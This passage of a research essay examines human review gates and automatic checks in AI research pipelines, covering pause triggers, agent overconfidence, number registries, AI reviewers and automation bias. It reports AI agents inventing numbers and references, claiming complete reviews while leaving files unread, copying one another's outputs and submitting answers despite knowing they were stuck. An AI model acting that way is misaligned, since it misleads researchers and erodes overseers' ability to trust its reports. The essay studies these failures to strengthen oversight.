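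A fixed gate in effect uses the average p for its stage, whereas an agent could use the p for each choice. Suppose there are 100 choices, ten of them wrong, with d = 0.5 and the other numbers as before. Stopping at all 100 takes 50 hours and saves 100 hours, for a net gain of 50. A perfect trigger would pause only at the ten wrong choices and gain 95 hours. But a trigger that pauses ten times at random would catch one wrong choice on average and gain only 5 hours, far less than stopping every time.

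### SmartPause: a threshold that adapts to the researcher

*AutoResearchClaw* includes a mechanism called SmartPause, which works as follows:

1. At each stage, the system estimates how uncertain it is.
2. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the run stops and the researcher sees the decision. Otherwise the run continues.
3. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past responses. Stages where the researcher often overrides the system pause more often, and stages where the researcher nearly always approves run unattended.

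In the bus study, if a researcher kept correcting the sample restrictions but never changed the standard errors, the agent would soon ask mostly about sample restrictions. That would be a sensible use of the researcher's time.

*AutoResearchClaw* compared seven levels of human involvement, but only one used smart pauses, and it also included human input at six fixed stages. The results therefore can't show what the smart pauses added. The human input was also scripted in advance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the threshold would adapt to a real person.

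### A separate agent that continues or pauses

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, describe a system called Deep Research. In each cycle it plans tasks, runs literature searches and data analyses, updates its hypothesis and proposes the next steps. In semi-autonomous mode, a separate agent then decides whether to start another cycle or wait for the user. It should pause for any of seven reasons:

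- The findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis.
- The user's question has several possible meanings, or the next step may not fit the user's goals.
- The suggested next steps lead in incompatible directions.
- The same evidence supports competing conclusions.
- The next step is a complex analysis that the user did not request.
- The hypothesis is stable and well supported, so more work would add little.
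- The research has already answered the question well enough.

By default, this mode allows at most five cycles, compared with 20 in fully autonomous mode.

A written reason is easier to review than an uncertainty score, because the user can see why the agent paused and can disagree. But the last two reasons are about when to end the search, not about a doubtful choice. An agent that pauses once the hypothesis looks well supported, and otherwise continues, comes close to optional stopping.

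The list also works only if the problem is visible in the agent's findings. The false zeros from the 31 schools would probably trigger none of the seven reasons, since the zeros make free bus travel look effective and don't contradict anything.

Weidener and colleagues support selective pauses by pointing out that small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, a run of 100 steps fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of the time. That is a good reason to check the work somewhere, but it isn't evidence that an agent will choose the right places. They benchmarked only the part of the system that analyses data, so the pause mode remains untested.

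### Checkpoints written into an approved plan

In *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026), an agent ran an instrument that measures the composition of thin films by eroding their surface with ions. Each measurement destroys the spot it measures, so a mistake can use up irreplaceable material.

1. The researcher describes the questions, the quality requirements and what to do when a measurement fails.
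2. The agent drafts a plan, and the researcher decides whether these are the right measurements.
3. The agent turns the plan into a program. The researcher checks that it is safe, starting with the safety limits, and launches it by hand.
4. At each checkpoint in the plan, the program waits for the agent to choose one of four permitted decisions.

The agent can accept the measurement, correct a setting and measure again at a spare location, repeat the measurement once with the same settings, or hold the run and call the researcher. It must hold the run if it can't classify a problem. Steps 2 and 3 are human gates. The checkpoints are automatic checks that can lead to a human gate.

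Even the corrections follow a formula from the plan:

new setting = current setting × measured value / target value.

For example, each measurement was supposed to yield 50 to 60 data points across the film. If the agent aims for 55 and gets 48, it shortens the bursts that remove material by about 13 percent, which gives more points on the next attempt.

In one 8.1-hour session, the agent took 35 measurements and rejected five. Three needed a corrected setting, and the other two came from a fault in the ion source. The agent repeated the first failed measurement, found the signal still about 30 percent too low, and called the operator, who realigned the source. People attended the instrument for 40 minutes in total, and nobody intervened in the last 6.7 hours.

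Ievlev and colleagues did not do a comparison run. They argue that a fixed script would have kept measuring with the faulty source, but a rule-based program they wrote afterwards reproduced the agent's decisions from the logged data. They reply that nobody knows before a run which rules it will need. This is partly convincing, but most people could write the rule "call someone if the repeat also fails" in advance.

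The design would suit much of the data cleaning in an empirical study. For example, the plan for the bus study could require the agent to pause the run whenever a school reports an absence rate of exactly zero. The criteria for pausing should concern data quality, as they did for the films, and not the size of the estimated effect.

### What people did during a long run

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, recorded every human intervention in a study of copper-zinc alloys that lasted several weeks and took 13,679 tool calls. A separate auditor agent reviewed the work after events such as repeated failures, contradictory evidence or a new scientific claim, and it could refer a problem to a person. The record has seven categories:

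| Category | What the person does | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | Sets the question, scope and resources | 1 |
| Domain clarification | Supplies missing scientific information | 0 |
| Local correction | Fixes a simulation, software or analysis | 3 |
| Goal steering | Changes or reprioritises the goal | 2 |
| Method constraint | Requires or rules out a method | 1 |
| Auditor escalation | Settles a conflict or approves a choice at a fork | 9 |
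| Termination decision | Stops or redirects the research | 0 |

The system saved the three local corrections and the method constraint as reusable instructions, and the problems they addressed did not recur, so later runs may need fewer interventions.

One of the nine approvals changed a main finding. The draft claimed that formate, a molecule on the alloy's surface, had opposite effects on two crystal faces. The auditor noticed that the faces also carried different amounts of formate. A person approved moving computing time to a matched comparison, which showed that small amounts of formate had the same effect on both faces.

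The method constraint is more questionable. It excluded eight results larger than 0.5 electronvolts, on the grounds that the surface had rearranged itself in those simulations. The physical reason may be sound, but the rule drops observations according to their outcome, which can hide real effects. Human interventions can therefore introduce new analytic choices as well as settle existing ones. Fei and colleagues had only one run and did not test what would have happened without the human decisions.

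### Do agents know when to ask?

The most direct evidence comes from coding. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five necessary details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task asked for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", much as a study might ask about trading volume without specifying dollars or shares. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the altered details. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

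| Model and type of task | Solved with all details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
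| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

These figures allow a rough estimate for the example of 100 choices, where stopping every time gained 50 hours. A trigger as good as Opus on database tasks would gain about 56 hours, and one as good as Opus on programming tasks only about 28. This assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to notice a mistake whether the agent stops every time or only when triggered, though a specific question from the agent might well help the reviewer notice it.

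The GPT models mostly failed to detect that anything was missing. Opus often did detect it, but in 45 percent of one class of failures it identified in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A separate program that forces a pause could help with such failures.

The benchmark results also support pausing in the middle of a run. When Opus could read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 percent. A gate at the start would miss many problems that become visible only during the work.

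Training also seems to improve how models ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on one of the two task types helped with the other. The models in the table all date from early 2026, so current models may already ask better questions.

### A confident error raises no alarm

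A trigger based on uncertainty fails when the agent is wrong but confident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had solved a coding task. After reviewing the finished work, Gemini 3 Pro estimated an average 77 percent chance of success, but the true success rate was 22 percent.

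Errors of that size can reverse the pause rule's decision. With d = 0.2, L = 5 and c = 0.5, an estimated error rate of 23 percent gives an expected saving of 0.23 hours, which is less than c, so the agent continues. At the true rate of 78 percent, the expected saving is 0.78 hours, which is more than c, so the agent should have paused.

The models' confidence estimates barely separated good work from bad, so lowering the threshold would not solve the problem as it would if they were overconfident by the same amount every time. Given one success and one failure at random, the three models rated the success higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Confidence often fell during a run, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

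Telling the model to look for bugs helped, but the model still rated 45 percent of the failures at least 70 percent likely to be successes, down from 72 percent.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident, which may also be a problem for research agents. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tries to improve agents' confidence estimates by using the record of the whole run instead of only its final output. Such methods need many completed runs with known outcomes, which coding tasks can supply but causal studies usually can't.

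Triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence are safer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built one into NORA for any use of synthetic data. A trigger must also be able to stop the run. In one *AutoResearchClaw* study where every result was zero, a warning appeared but the run continued.

### How approvals can switch off the pauses

A second weakness of an adaptive threshold such as SmartPause is that it learns from the reviewer's overrides. If the reviewer overrides only the mistakes they notice, the override rate is about p × d. With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, that is 5 percent, so the chance of 20 approvals in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it also produces 20 approvals in a row, however bad the choices are. The threshold can't distinguish these cases, so it makes pauses rarer in both.

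Under the pause rule, the agent is right to skip a pause if the reviewer would approve anything. But the mistakes remain, and catching them requires a better reviewer or an automatic check. Once the pauses stop, the reviewer also has no chance to override the agent, so there are no new overrides to show that the pauses should resume. Fei and colleagues list nine approvals at forks and no refusals. An agent whose threshold for asking was trained on that record might have stopped asking before the formate comparison.

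One solution is to set a minimum level of human review that the approval history can't lower. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system in which high-risk confirmations and permission requests need a person even at its highest level of autonomy. A pipeline could also pause at a small random share of the remaining choices to keep collecting evidence for setting the threshold. Some of those pauses could contain a deliberate mistake, such as a sample restriction that filters on the outcome. The share of planted mistakes that the reviewer catches would estimate d, and dividing the override rate by d would estimate p.

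## What automatic checks can and cannot replace

Every pause for human review slows the research, so programs should check whatever they can check reliably. How much a check can show depends on what it compares the study with.

| Check | What it compares | What it would miss in the bus study |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The reported estimate with a fresh run of the code | The false zeros, which give −0.9 every time |
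| Number registry | Each number in the manuscript with the logged output | A correct −0.2 presented as proof that free travel improves education |
| Citation lookup | Each reference with bibliographic databases | A real article that doesn't support the sentence citing it |
| AI reviewer | The study with what the model has learned about good research | The truancy campaign, which appears in none of the files |

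Recomputation, registry checks and citation lookups have right answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the study. They work best when the analysis runs in deterministic code, as it does in HLER. An AI reviewer can cover much more, including the study's design and wording, but someone still has to decide whether to trust its judgment.

### Matching every number to an output

Language models can write a plausible number that no analysis produced. *AutoResearchClaw* guards against this with a registry of every value the experiments logged, grouped by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but can't change it. A program then extracts each number from the draft and looks for it under the matching condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the program rejects the document. In other sections, it replaces unmatched numbers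 with a visible placeholder.

Sorting by condition matters because a number from the log can be reported under the wrong condition. The log of the bus study contains two estimates, −0.9 with the 31 schools and −0.2 without them. If the manuscript gave −0.9 as the estimate without those schools, a plain search of the log would find the number and miss the error, while a search under the right condition would catch it.

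The system also looks up every reference in bibliographic databases by identifier or title. A language model then assesses whether the reference is relevant, so the check depends partly on the model's judgment.

An experiment on ten machine-learning topics measured the registry's contribution. The pipeline ran three times on each topic without human input, and only the highest-scoring paper counted.

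| | With the registry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers completed | 10 | 10 |
| Average quality score, out of 10 | 5.62 | 5.48 |
| Papers accepted (a score of 5 or more) | 3 | 5 |
| Accepted papers with values found in no measurement record | 0 | 3 |

Removing the registry increased the number of accepted papers from three to five, but a manual audit found that three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. Only two accepted papers had no invented values, compared with three when the registry was on. The quality scores did not reflect this problem.

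Ten topics are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and keeping the best of three runs may have made the problem look worse than it is. If invented values raise a paper's score, this selection favors papers that contain them. Still, the experiment is a good reason to run the registry check before any reviewer, human or AI, sees the manuscript.

The same system will not draft a paper if the experiments produced no usable results. In a separate trial with scripted human input, 13 of 70 runs failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at this check. The check is sensible, but it responds the same way to a missing software package as to an overly ambitious design. A person needs to know which of these happened to decide what to do next.

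### When every number is real

One of the ten topics, T10, was which form of cross-validation works best with small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. In the run without human input, *AutoResearchClaw* compared eight strategies and got exactly zero bias and zero variance for all of them.

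The experiment had evidently broken, since eight different methods would hardly give identical, perfect results. But the manuscript passed the numeric check because it accurately reported the zeros that the experiment had logged. The system's final quality review gave the paper only 4 out of 10, below the mark for acceptance, but by then the pipeline had already written a full manuscript based on these results.

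A second run on the same topic received guidance at several stages, including an instruction to check that the strategies produced different results. It reported real differences among nine methods and scored 8. Because the guidance was scripted, this comparison shows the value of a good instruction but does not show that a person would have spotted the zeros.

Code could have stopped the first run if the program that warned about the identical results had also had the power to block it. It is harder to think of each such rule beforehand. "Stop if all conditions give the same result" is obvious after T10, and "stop if a school reports no absence at all" is obvious after the bus study, but neither rule would catch the truancy campaign.

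### Agents that check other agents

Someone has to verify that an agent did what it reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of required files, and in 67.9 percent of runs the agent left at least one of them entirely unread. In 59 to 96 percent of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that it had left files unread. Runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

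Gao and Xiao therefore built their reassessment of ten published papers around files that another agent or a program can inspect. Before each run, a person approves a file that states the paper's main claim and the estimates to reproduce. The work then goes through these steps:

1. A reproduction agent recomputes the published estimates. The run stops if they are off by more than 15 percent, though in practice they matched almost exactly.
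2. A second agent lists the forks without judging them. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third agent rates every option and chooses the significance test before any new estimate exists. A script confirms that no option lacks a rating.
4. A fourth agent writes and runs the code for the approved combinations. If one proves impossible, the agent must record an error instead of substituting something similar.
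5. A fifth agent compares the code with the approved list, recomputes three estimates chosen at random, and can block the run. It also reviews every repair.
6. Two more agents compare the results with what the original authors wrote and assemble a report, in which a script must generate every number.

The code reviews recorded five blocking errors and 41 other major ones across the ten papers. Most were ordinary programming mistakes, but some would have produced convincing false results. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Another had let the real effect leak into a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist.

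A correction at this stage can change a conclusion. For Paper A, the assessment compared the estimated effect at the true date of a policy with estimates at 172 false dates. The data around many of the false dates included the true date, so the reviewer had the false dates moved further from it. The p-value for the typical estimate was then 0.035, whereas the original dates had given no significant result. The reason for the change is sound, but the reviewer was not blind to the estimates, because its instructions also told it to check its calculations against the results file. A newer model, asked only to judge the methods, later rejected this use of false dates altogether.

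### Who caught what

Gao and Xiao report in an appendix that people selected the papers, approved the file with the main claim, and checked the final reports, but changed none of the agents' estimates or ratings. The appendix lists no error that a person found first, and Gao and Xiao say that the machine reviewers had found the substantive errors before people looked at the same material.

This is encouraging for automated code review, but it doesn't fairly compare automated review with human review. The automated review came first and the agents fixed the errors it found, so fewer remained for people to find. We also can't tell from the record how many errors both missed.

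A better test would have an AI reviewer and a person examine the same unrepaired code separately. If they find errors independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total:

total errors ≈ (found by the AI × found by the person) / found by both.

Suppose the AI finds 40 errors, the person finds 20, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 20 / 16 = 50. Together they find 44, so about six remain undetected. If some errors are hard for both to see, the true number of undetected errors is higher.

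People also approved the file that specified each paper's main result, and no later check could correct a mistake in that decision. If the file had specified the wrong estimate, the agents would have tested the wrong claim. Gao and Xiao call this file the pipeline's most consequential human input.

### What AI peer review changed

The code reviewer could compare the code with a written list. AI reviewers achieved much less when Gao and Xiao asked them for general criticism. In the experiment with 150 agents and ten years of trading data, two AI evaluators rated each report and described the main weaknesses of its statistical strategy. The agents then revised their work.

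Of the 150 agents, 42 percent changed at least one measure, so they responded to the reviews. But the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11 percent for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved towards the median and 36 percent moved away from it.

The reviews may still have been good. Dollar volume and share volume are both valid measures, so a good reviewer has no reason to make the agents agree on one. But the reviews evidently didn't settle which quantity the question was about.

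Next, every agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its work again. This time, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99 percent among agents that ended up with the same type of measure. On market efficiency, 71 percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, the measure in the top-rated reports.

The volume estimates show why this agreement deserves little trust. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, most would have ended up using it. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the examples.

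A pipeline that treats agreement among agents as a check must prevent them from seeing one another's work until all have finished. Asking them not to look at it may not be enough. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs without isolated workspaces, agents found and copied one another's outputs.

The contrast with the code reviews may partly reflect their use of newer models, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Reading a script is enough to check whether it clusters standard errors by county, as the approved plan says, while the choice between dollars and shares as the better measure depends on what the reader wants to know.

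### How AI reviewers rate finished studies

Many pipelines use an AI reviewer as the last check before release, so its scores need to separate good studies from bad ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had six experts and three AI models rate NORA's three geographic studies on a ten-point scale. The experts' average score was 6.01, and the models' was 7.73.

| | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 7.0 | 7.1 |
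| Writing quality | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Rigor | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| All seven criteria | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Subtracting 1.7 points from the models' scores would not correct them, because the gap between the models and the experts varies by quality. The models score code about the same as the experts do, but they score rigor, the most important quality to judge at a gate, three points higher. For the New Jersey study, which relied on an incomplete map of the town's houses, the models gave an average of 8.0 for rigor and the experts 4.7.

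Three studies are a small sample, and the experts disagreed with each other. Their scores for the rigor of the New Jersey study ranged from 1 to 8. The average scores are more convincing than any one expert's score would have been.

A larger evaluation suggests that part of the problem is what the reviewer gets to see. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45. It gave human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, an average of 5.42, weighted to match the conference's acceptance rate.

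By that measure, Claude Code writes papers as good as the typical human submission. But the reviewer's scores barely separated good human papers from bad ones. Accepted papers scored only 0.25 points higher than rejected papers, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores. When Zhang and colleagues turned its written reviews into decisions, the reviewer accepted 76 percent of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52 percent of those that the conference had rejected.

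The conference accepts about 32 percent of submissions. Among those that the AI reviewer would accept, the share that the conference also accepted would be

(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 41 percent.

A favorable review thus raises the chance only from 32 to 41 percent. Conference decisions are an imperfect measure of quality, but a reviewer this weak can't replace a release gate.

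Zhang and colleagues then gave AI reviewers the code, logs and results along with each manuscript. Average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on which agent wrote the papers. Finally, two of the researchers inspected every paper and its files by hand.

| Share of papers with | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
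| Invented or inaccurate references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

A registry and a citation lookup should catch most of the problems in the top two rows. If the plan is in a structured file, code could also find many of the missing experiments. But Codex, which rarely invented anything, tested too little in 41 percent of its papers, for example by using a single small dataset. Even perfect records wouldn't have prevented this, because deciding how much evidence a claim needs takes judgment.

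Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference, including those the AI reviewers had rated favorably. The inspectors had read the AI reviews first, so their judgment was not independent. The agents date from early 2026, and newer ones may fabricate less.

### A complete report of a bad study

Reporting checklists look like a way to score quality automatically, because a model can go through one item by item and return a completeness score. The best known for observational studies in medicine is STROBE. According to EQUATOR Network's *The STROBE reporting checklist*, authors use it to show that a manuscript follows the STROBE reporting guideline.

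*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026) compared two commercial models with human reviewers on rheumatology articles. It found the models useful for basic screening but concluded that evaluating the methods still needs expert judgment. The articles came from leading journals that require the STROBE checklist, so the models may do worse on ordinary manuscripts.

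A perfect completeness score would only mean that the manuscript describes what the researchers did. The bus study could report its data sources, sample and statistical model in full and still count software errors at 31 schools as perfect attendance. A low score is more useful, because a reviewer can't judge a choice that the manuscript leaves out. An automatic check can therefore send back an incomplete manuscript, but it shouldn't release a manuscript just because it is complete.

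### Which gates code can take over

A gate can run without a person if its decisions can be checked without relying on the judgment the gate exists to make. Most gates in a research pipeline include some decisions that can be checked this way and some that can't.

| Gate | Code can establish | A person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Which values are missing or suspicious | Why 31 schools report no absence |
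| Question | Whether the data contain the necessary variables | Whether the answer would matter to anyone |
| Sample | Whether the code applied the approved restrictions | Whether to leave out pupils who walk to school |
| Design | Whether the plan came before the results | Whether anything else changed in autumn 2018 |
| Release | Whether numbers, references and decision rules match | Whether the evidence supports the claims |

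Splitting the gates this way would save people a lot of tedious work, such as comparing a table with a log file at a release gate. Some sample restrictions could also move to the middle column if the data record when each variable was measured. In the training example, code could detect that "employed" was measured a year after the lottery and stop the run before anyone had to review it.

Automatic checks can also apply settled statistical rules, but a newer model doesn't necessarily help where no rule is settled. Gao and Xiao gave a third, newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the three papers on which their first two models had chosen different significance tests. It didn't resolve the disagreement, and for two of the papers it declined to approve any p-value. All three models agreed on a fourth paper, where textbooks give a clear answer.

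AI reviewers are still worth running on the decisions in the right-hand column, as long as a person makes the final decision. The manuscript-only reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' evaluation would have rejected 24 percent of the papers that the conference accepted, so even its rejections are too unreliable to be final. A specific objection, such as "The comparison county's data end in June", is more useful than a score, such as a 6 for rigor, because a person can check it in a minute.

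Researchers could hand more of these decisions to an AI reviewer after testing it, as they would a human reviewer, on studies with planted mistakes and counting how many sound studies it rejects. Because they know which mistakes they planted, they can check the reviewer's judgments against an independent answer, which ordinary research lacks. However, this only tests for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant.

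## What the person at the gate notices

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the flaws planted to test them, and that training made little difference.

The earlier example of 100 studies, 30 of them unsound, assumed a reviewer who blocks 80 percent of the unsound studies and 10 percent of the sound ones, which lowers the unsound share from 30 to 9 percent. If the reviewer blocks only 30 percent of the unsound studies, the share falls only to 25 percent. Real reviewers may do better, because a bad study often has several errors and finding one is enough to stop it. A reviewer with a 30 percent chance of noticing each of three independent errors finds at least one about 66 percent of the time.

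Reviewers also disagree with each other. The expert reviewers in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* had a pairwise agreement of only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If one person staffs a gate, the decision depends partly on who that person is.

### Why review can get worse with use

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, both observed with older automated systems. People overlook problems the system doesn't flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. In the bus study, a reviewer might miss the 31 false zeros because the agent's audit didn't mention them. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is for the result.

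*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes several ways that working with AI agents can weaken review. One is fluency, because people take a polished style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A research agent's manuscript will usually have both, even when its sample is bad.

Approval fatigue occurs when people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents also took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

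The slowest effect is loss of skill. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a system does more, its operators get less practice, which leaves them less prepared for the moments when they most need to step in. An economist who hasn't cleaned a dataset for two years may not think to ask why 31 schools report perfect attendance.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so these findings come from other researchers' studies, mostly of chatbots, coding agents and older kinds of automation. Some of the evidence is self-reported, and some is only loosely related to research gates, such as a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

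They go beyond this evidence when they argue that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight requires, and that training could make the problem worse. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, a system trained on those approvals may learn to write more of them. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

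They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This reply is less convincing for a gate that stops the run, since the reviewer then has time to think, but it becomes more convincing when a long queue of runs is waiting.

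### Checking published studies with and without AI

The most relevant experiment on finding errors in social science is *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study using its original data and code, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks.

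Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, the code or the data themselves. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the study's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
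| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with access to ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams, but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. The AI-led teams saw the study only through an AI model's account of it, so their results are a warning for any gate where the reviewer reads only the agent's own summary.

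Automation bias might explain why the AI-assisted teams missed more errors, but the experiment doesn't establish this. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found more errors, which suggested that the others relied on it too much. In the published version, the error counts have changed and the teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors, though the difference is not statistically significant. The human-only teams' advantage also came largely from those working in Stata, a statistics program.

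The average team missed 85 percent of the known errors in its study. The published estimates imply that even human-only teams missed roughly 78 percent, compared with 82 percent for AI-assisted teams and 93 percent for AI-led teams. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

In the earlier example of when to pause a run, a half-hour review was worthwhile only if the reviewer would notice at least a quarter of the mistakes. The human-only teams noticed about 22 percent with most of a day to look. But they received co-authorship however well they did, and they were searching a whole study for unspecified errors, which is much harder than answering a specific question such as why 31 schools report no absence.

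### What has changed with newer models

The 37 percent reproduction rate is out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that these agents are becoming reliable at running established analyses. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of rewriting the analysis code for 48 papers. The three best agents matched the sign of the original coefficients more than 85 percent of the time.

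Those agents worked alone, and nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of teams with current models. The closest study is a small experiment by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five of the paper's authors made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 by hand and 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4. The manual sessions lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with the agent, and five of them reached the three-hour limit. The agent did all the work after setup in 19 of its 25 sessions.

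That is a large saving, but the experiment measured time, not whether people noticed errors. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that people who reproduce a study by hand also come to understand its code and data. A reviewer at a gate relies on that understanding, so skipping the manual work may make the next decision harder.

### When people and AI do worse together

Similar problems occur outside social science. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing at a gate does. When people alone outperformed the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either.

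A reviewer should therefore help most with questions people answer better than the agent, such as whether anything else changed in the county's schools in autumn 2018. A reviewer may do harm by overruling the agent on questions it answers better. These experiments mostly tested older and simpler systems, so their averages may not hold for current research agents.

More recent work supports dividing the questions this way. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) covered 72 data-analysis projects and found that AI and human reviewers caught largely different problems. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that people often overlooked, while people were better at statistical interpretation and criticism that drew on knowledge of the subject.

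The order of work may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health-care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician and AI together outperformed either alone less often than expected. They did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. An ordinary gate is closer to a hand-off, because the agent finishes a stage before the reviewer looks at it.

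### Sixty-four hours of review a day

Suppose a run takes 22.5 minutes, which is realistic given that HLER's runs take less than half an hour. One pipeline working around the clock then completes

24 × 60 / 22.5 = 64 runs a day.

With three gates of 20 minutes each, every run needs an hour of review. At 64 runs a day, that takes eight people reviewing for eight hours each without a break. If there is only one reviewer, either the pipeline must slow to eight runs a day or the reviewer must make 192 decisions in eight hours, at two and a half minutes each.

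Even a slower pipeline can produce papers faster than one person can review them. The FARS system produced over 166 papers in about 417 hours, or nearly ten a day. With three 20-minute gates per paper, one reviewer would need almost ten hours every day.

Even 20 minutes may be too short. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the human-only teams that found a major error took an average of 110 minutes to find the first one, and most teams had about three members. The teams probably spent some of that time reproducing the results, which they did first. But if each gate took an hour, the same pipeline would need 192 hours of review a day, or 24 full-time reviewers.

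The number of runs should depend on the available review time. Otherwise the queue will grow until someone starts approving studies without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs of this, such as a reviewer spending less and less time on each decision while the approval rate stays the same. HLER's 280-run trial did not measure these signs in its reviewers.

### What to put in front of the reviewer

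A reviewer with 20 minutes can't read everything, but needs more than the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports a test by Luo and colleagues on a balanced set of cases, some with hidden flaws in their methods. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding files from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5 percent. A hurried reviewer may gain less from the extra files, so the pipeline should select the parts relevant to the decision.

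For the bus study, a single page could contain the following:

| What the reviewer sees | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Treat the autumn 2018 zeros at 31 schools as missing |
| Rejected alternatives | Keep the zeros as real, or drop the 31 schools entirely |
| Effect of the fork | Keeping the zeros moves the estimate by 0.7 percentage points |
| Failed diagnostics | The 31 schools report no absence in one term and normal absence in all the others |
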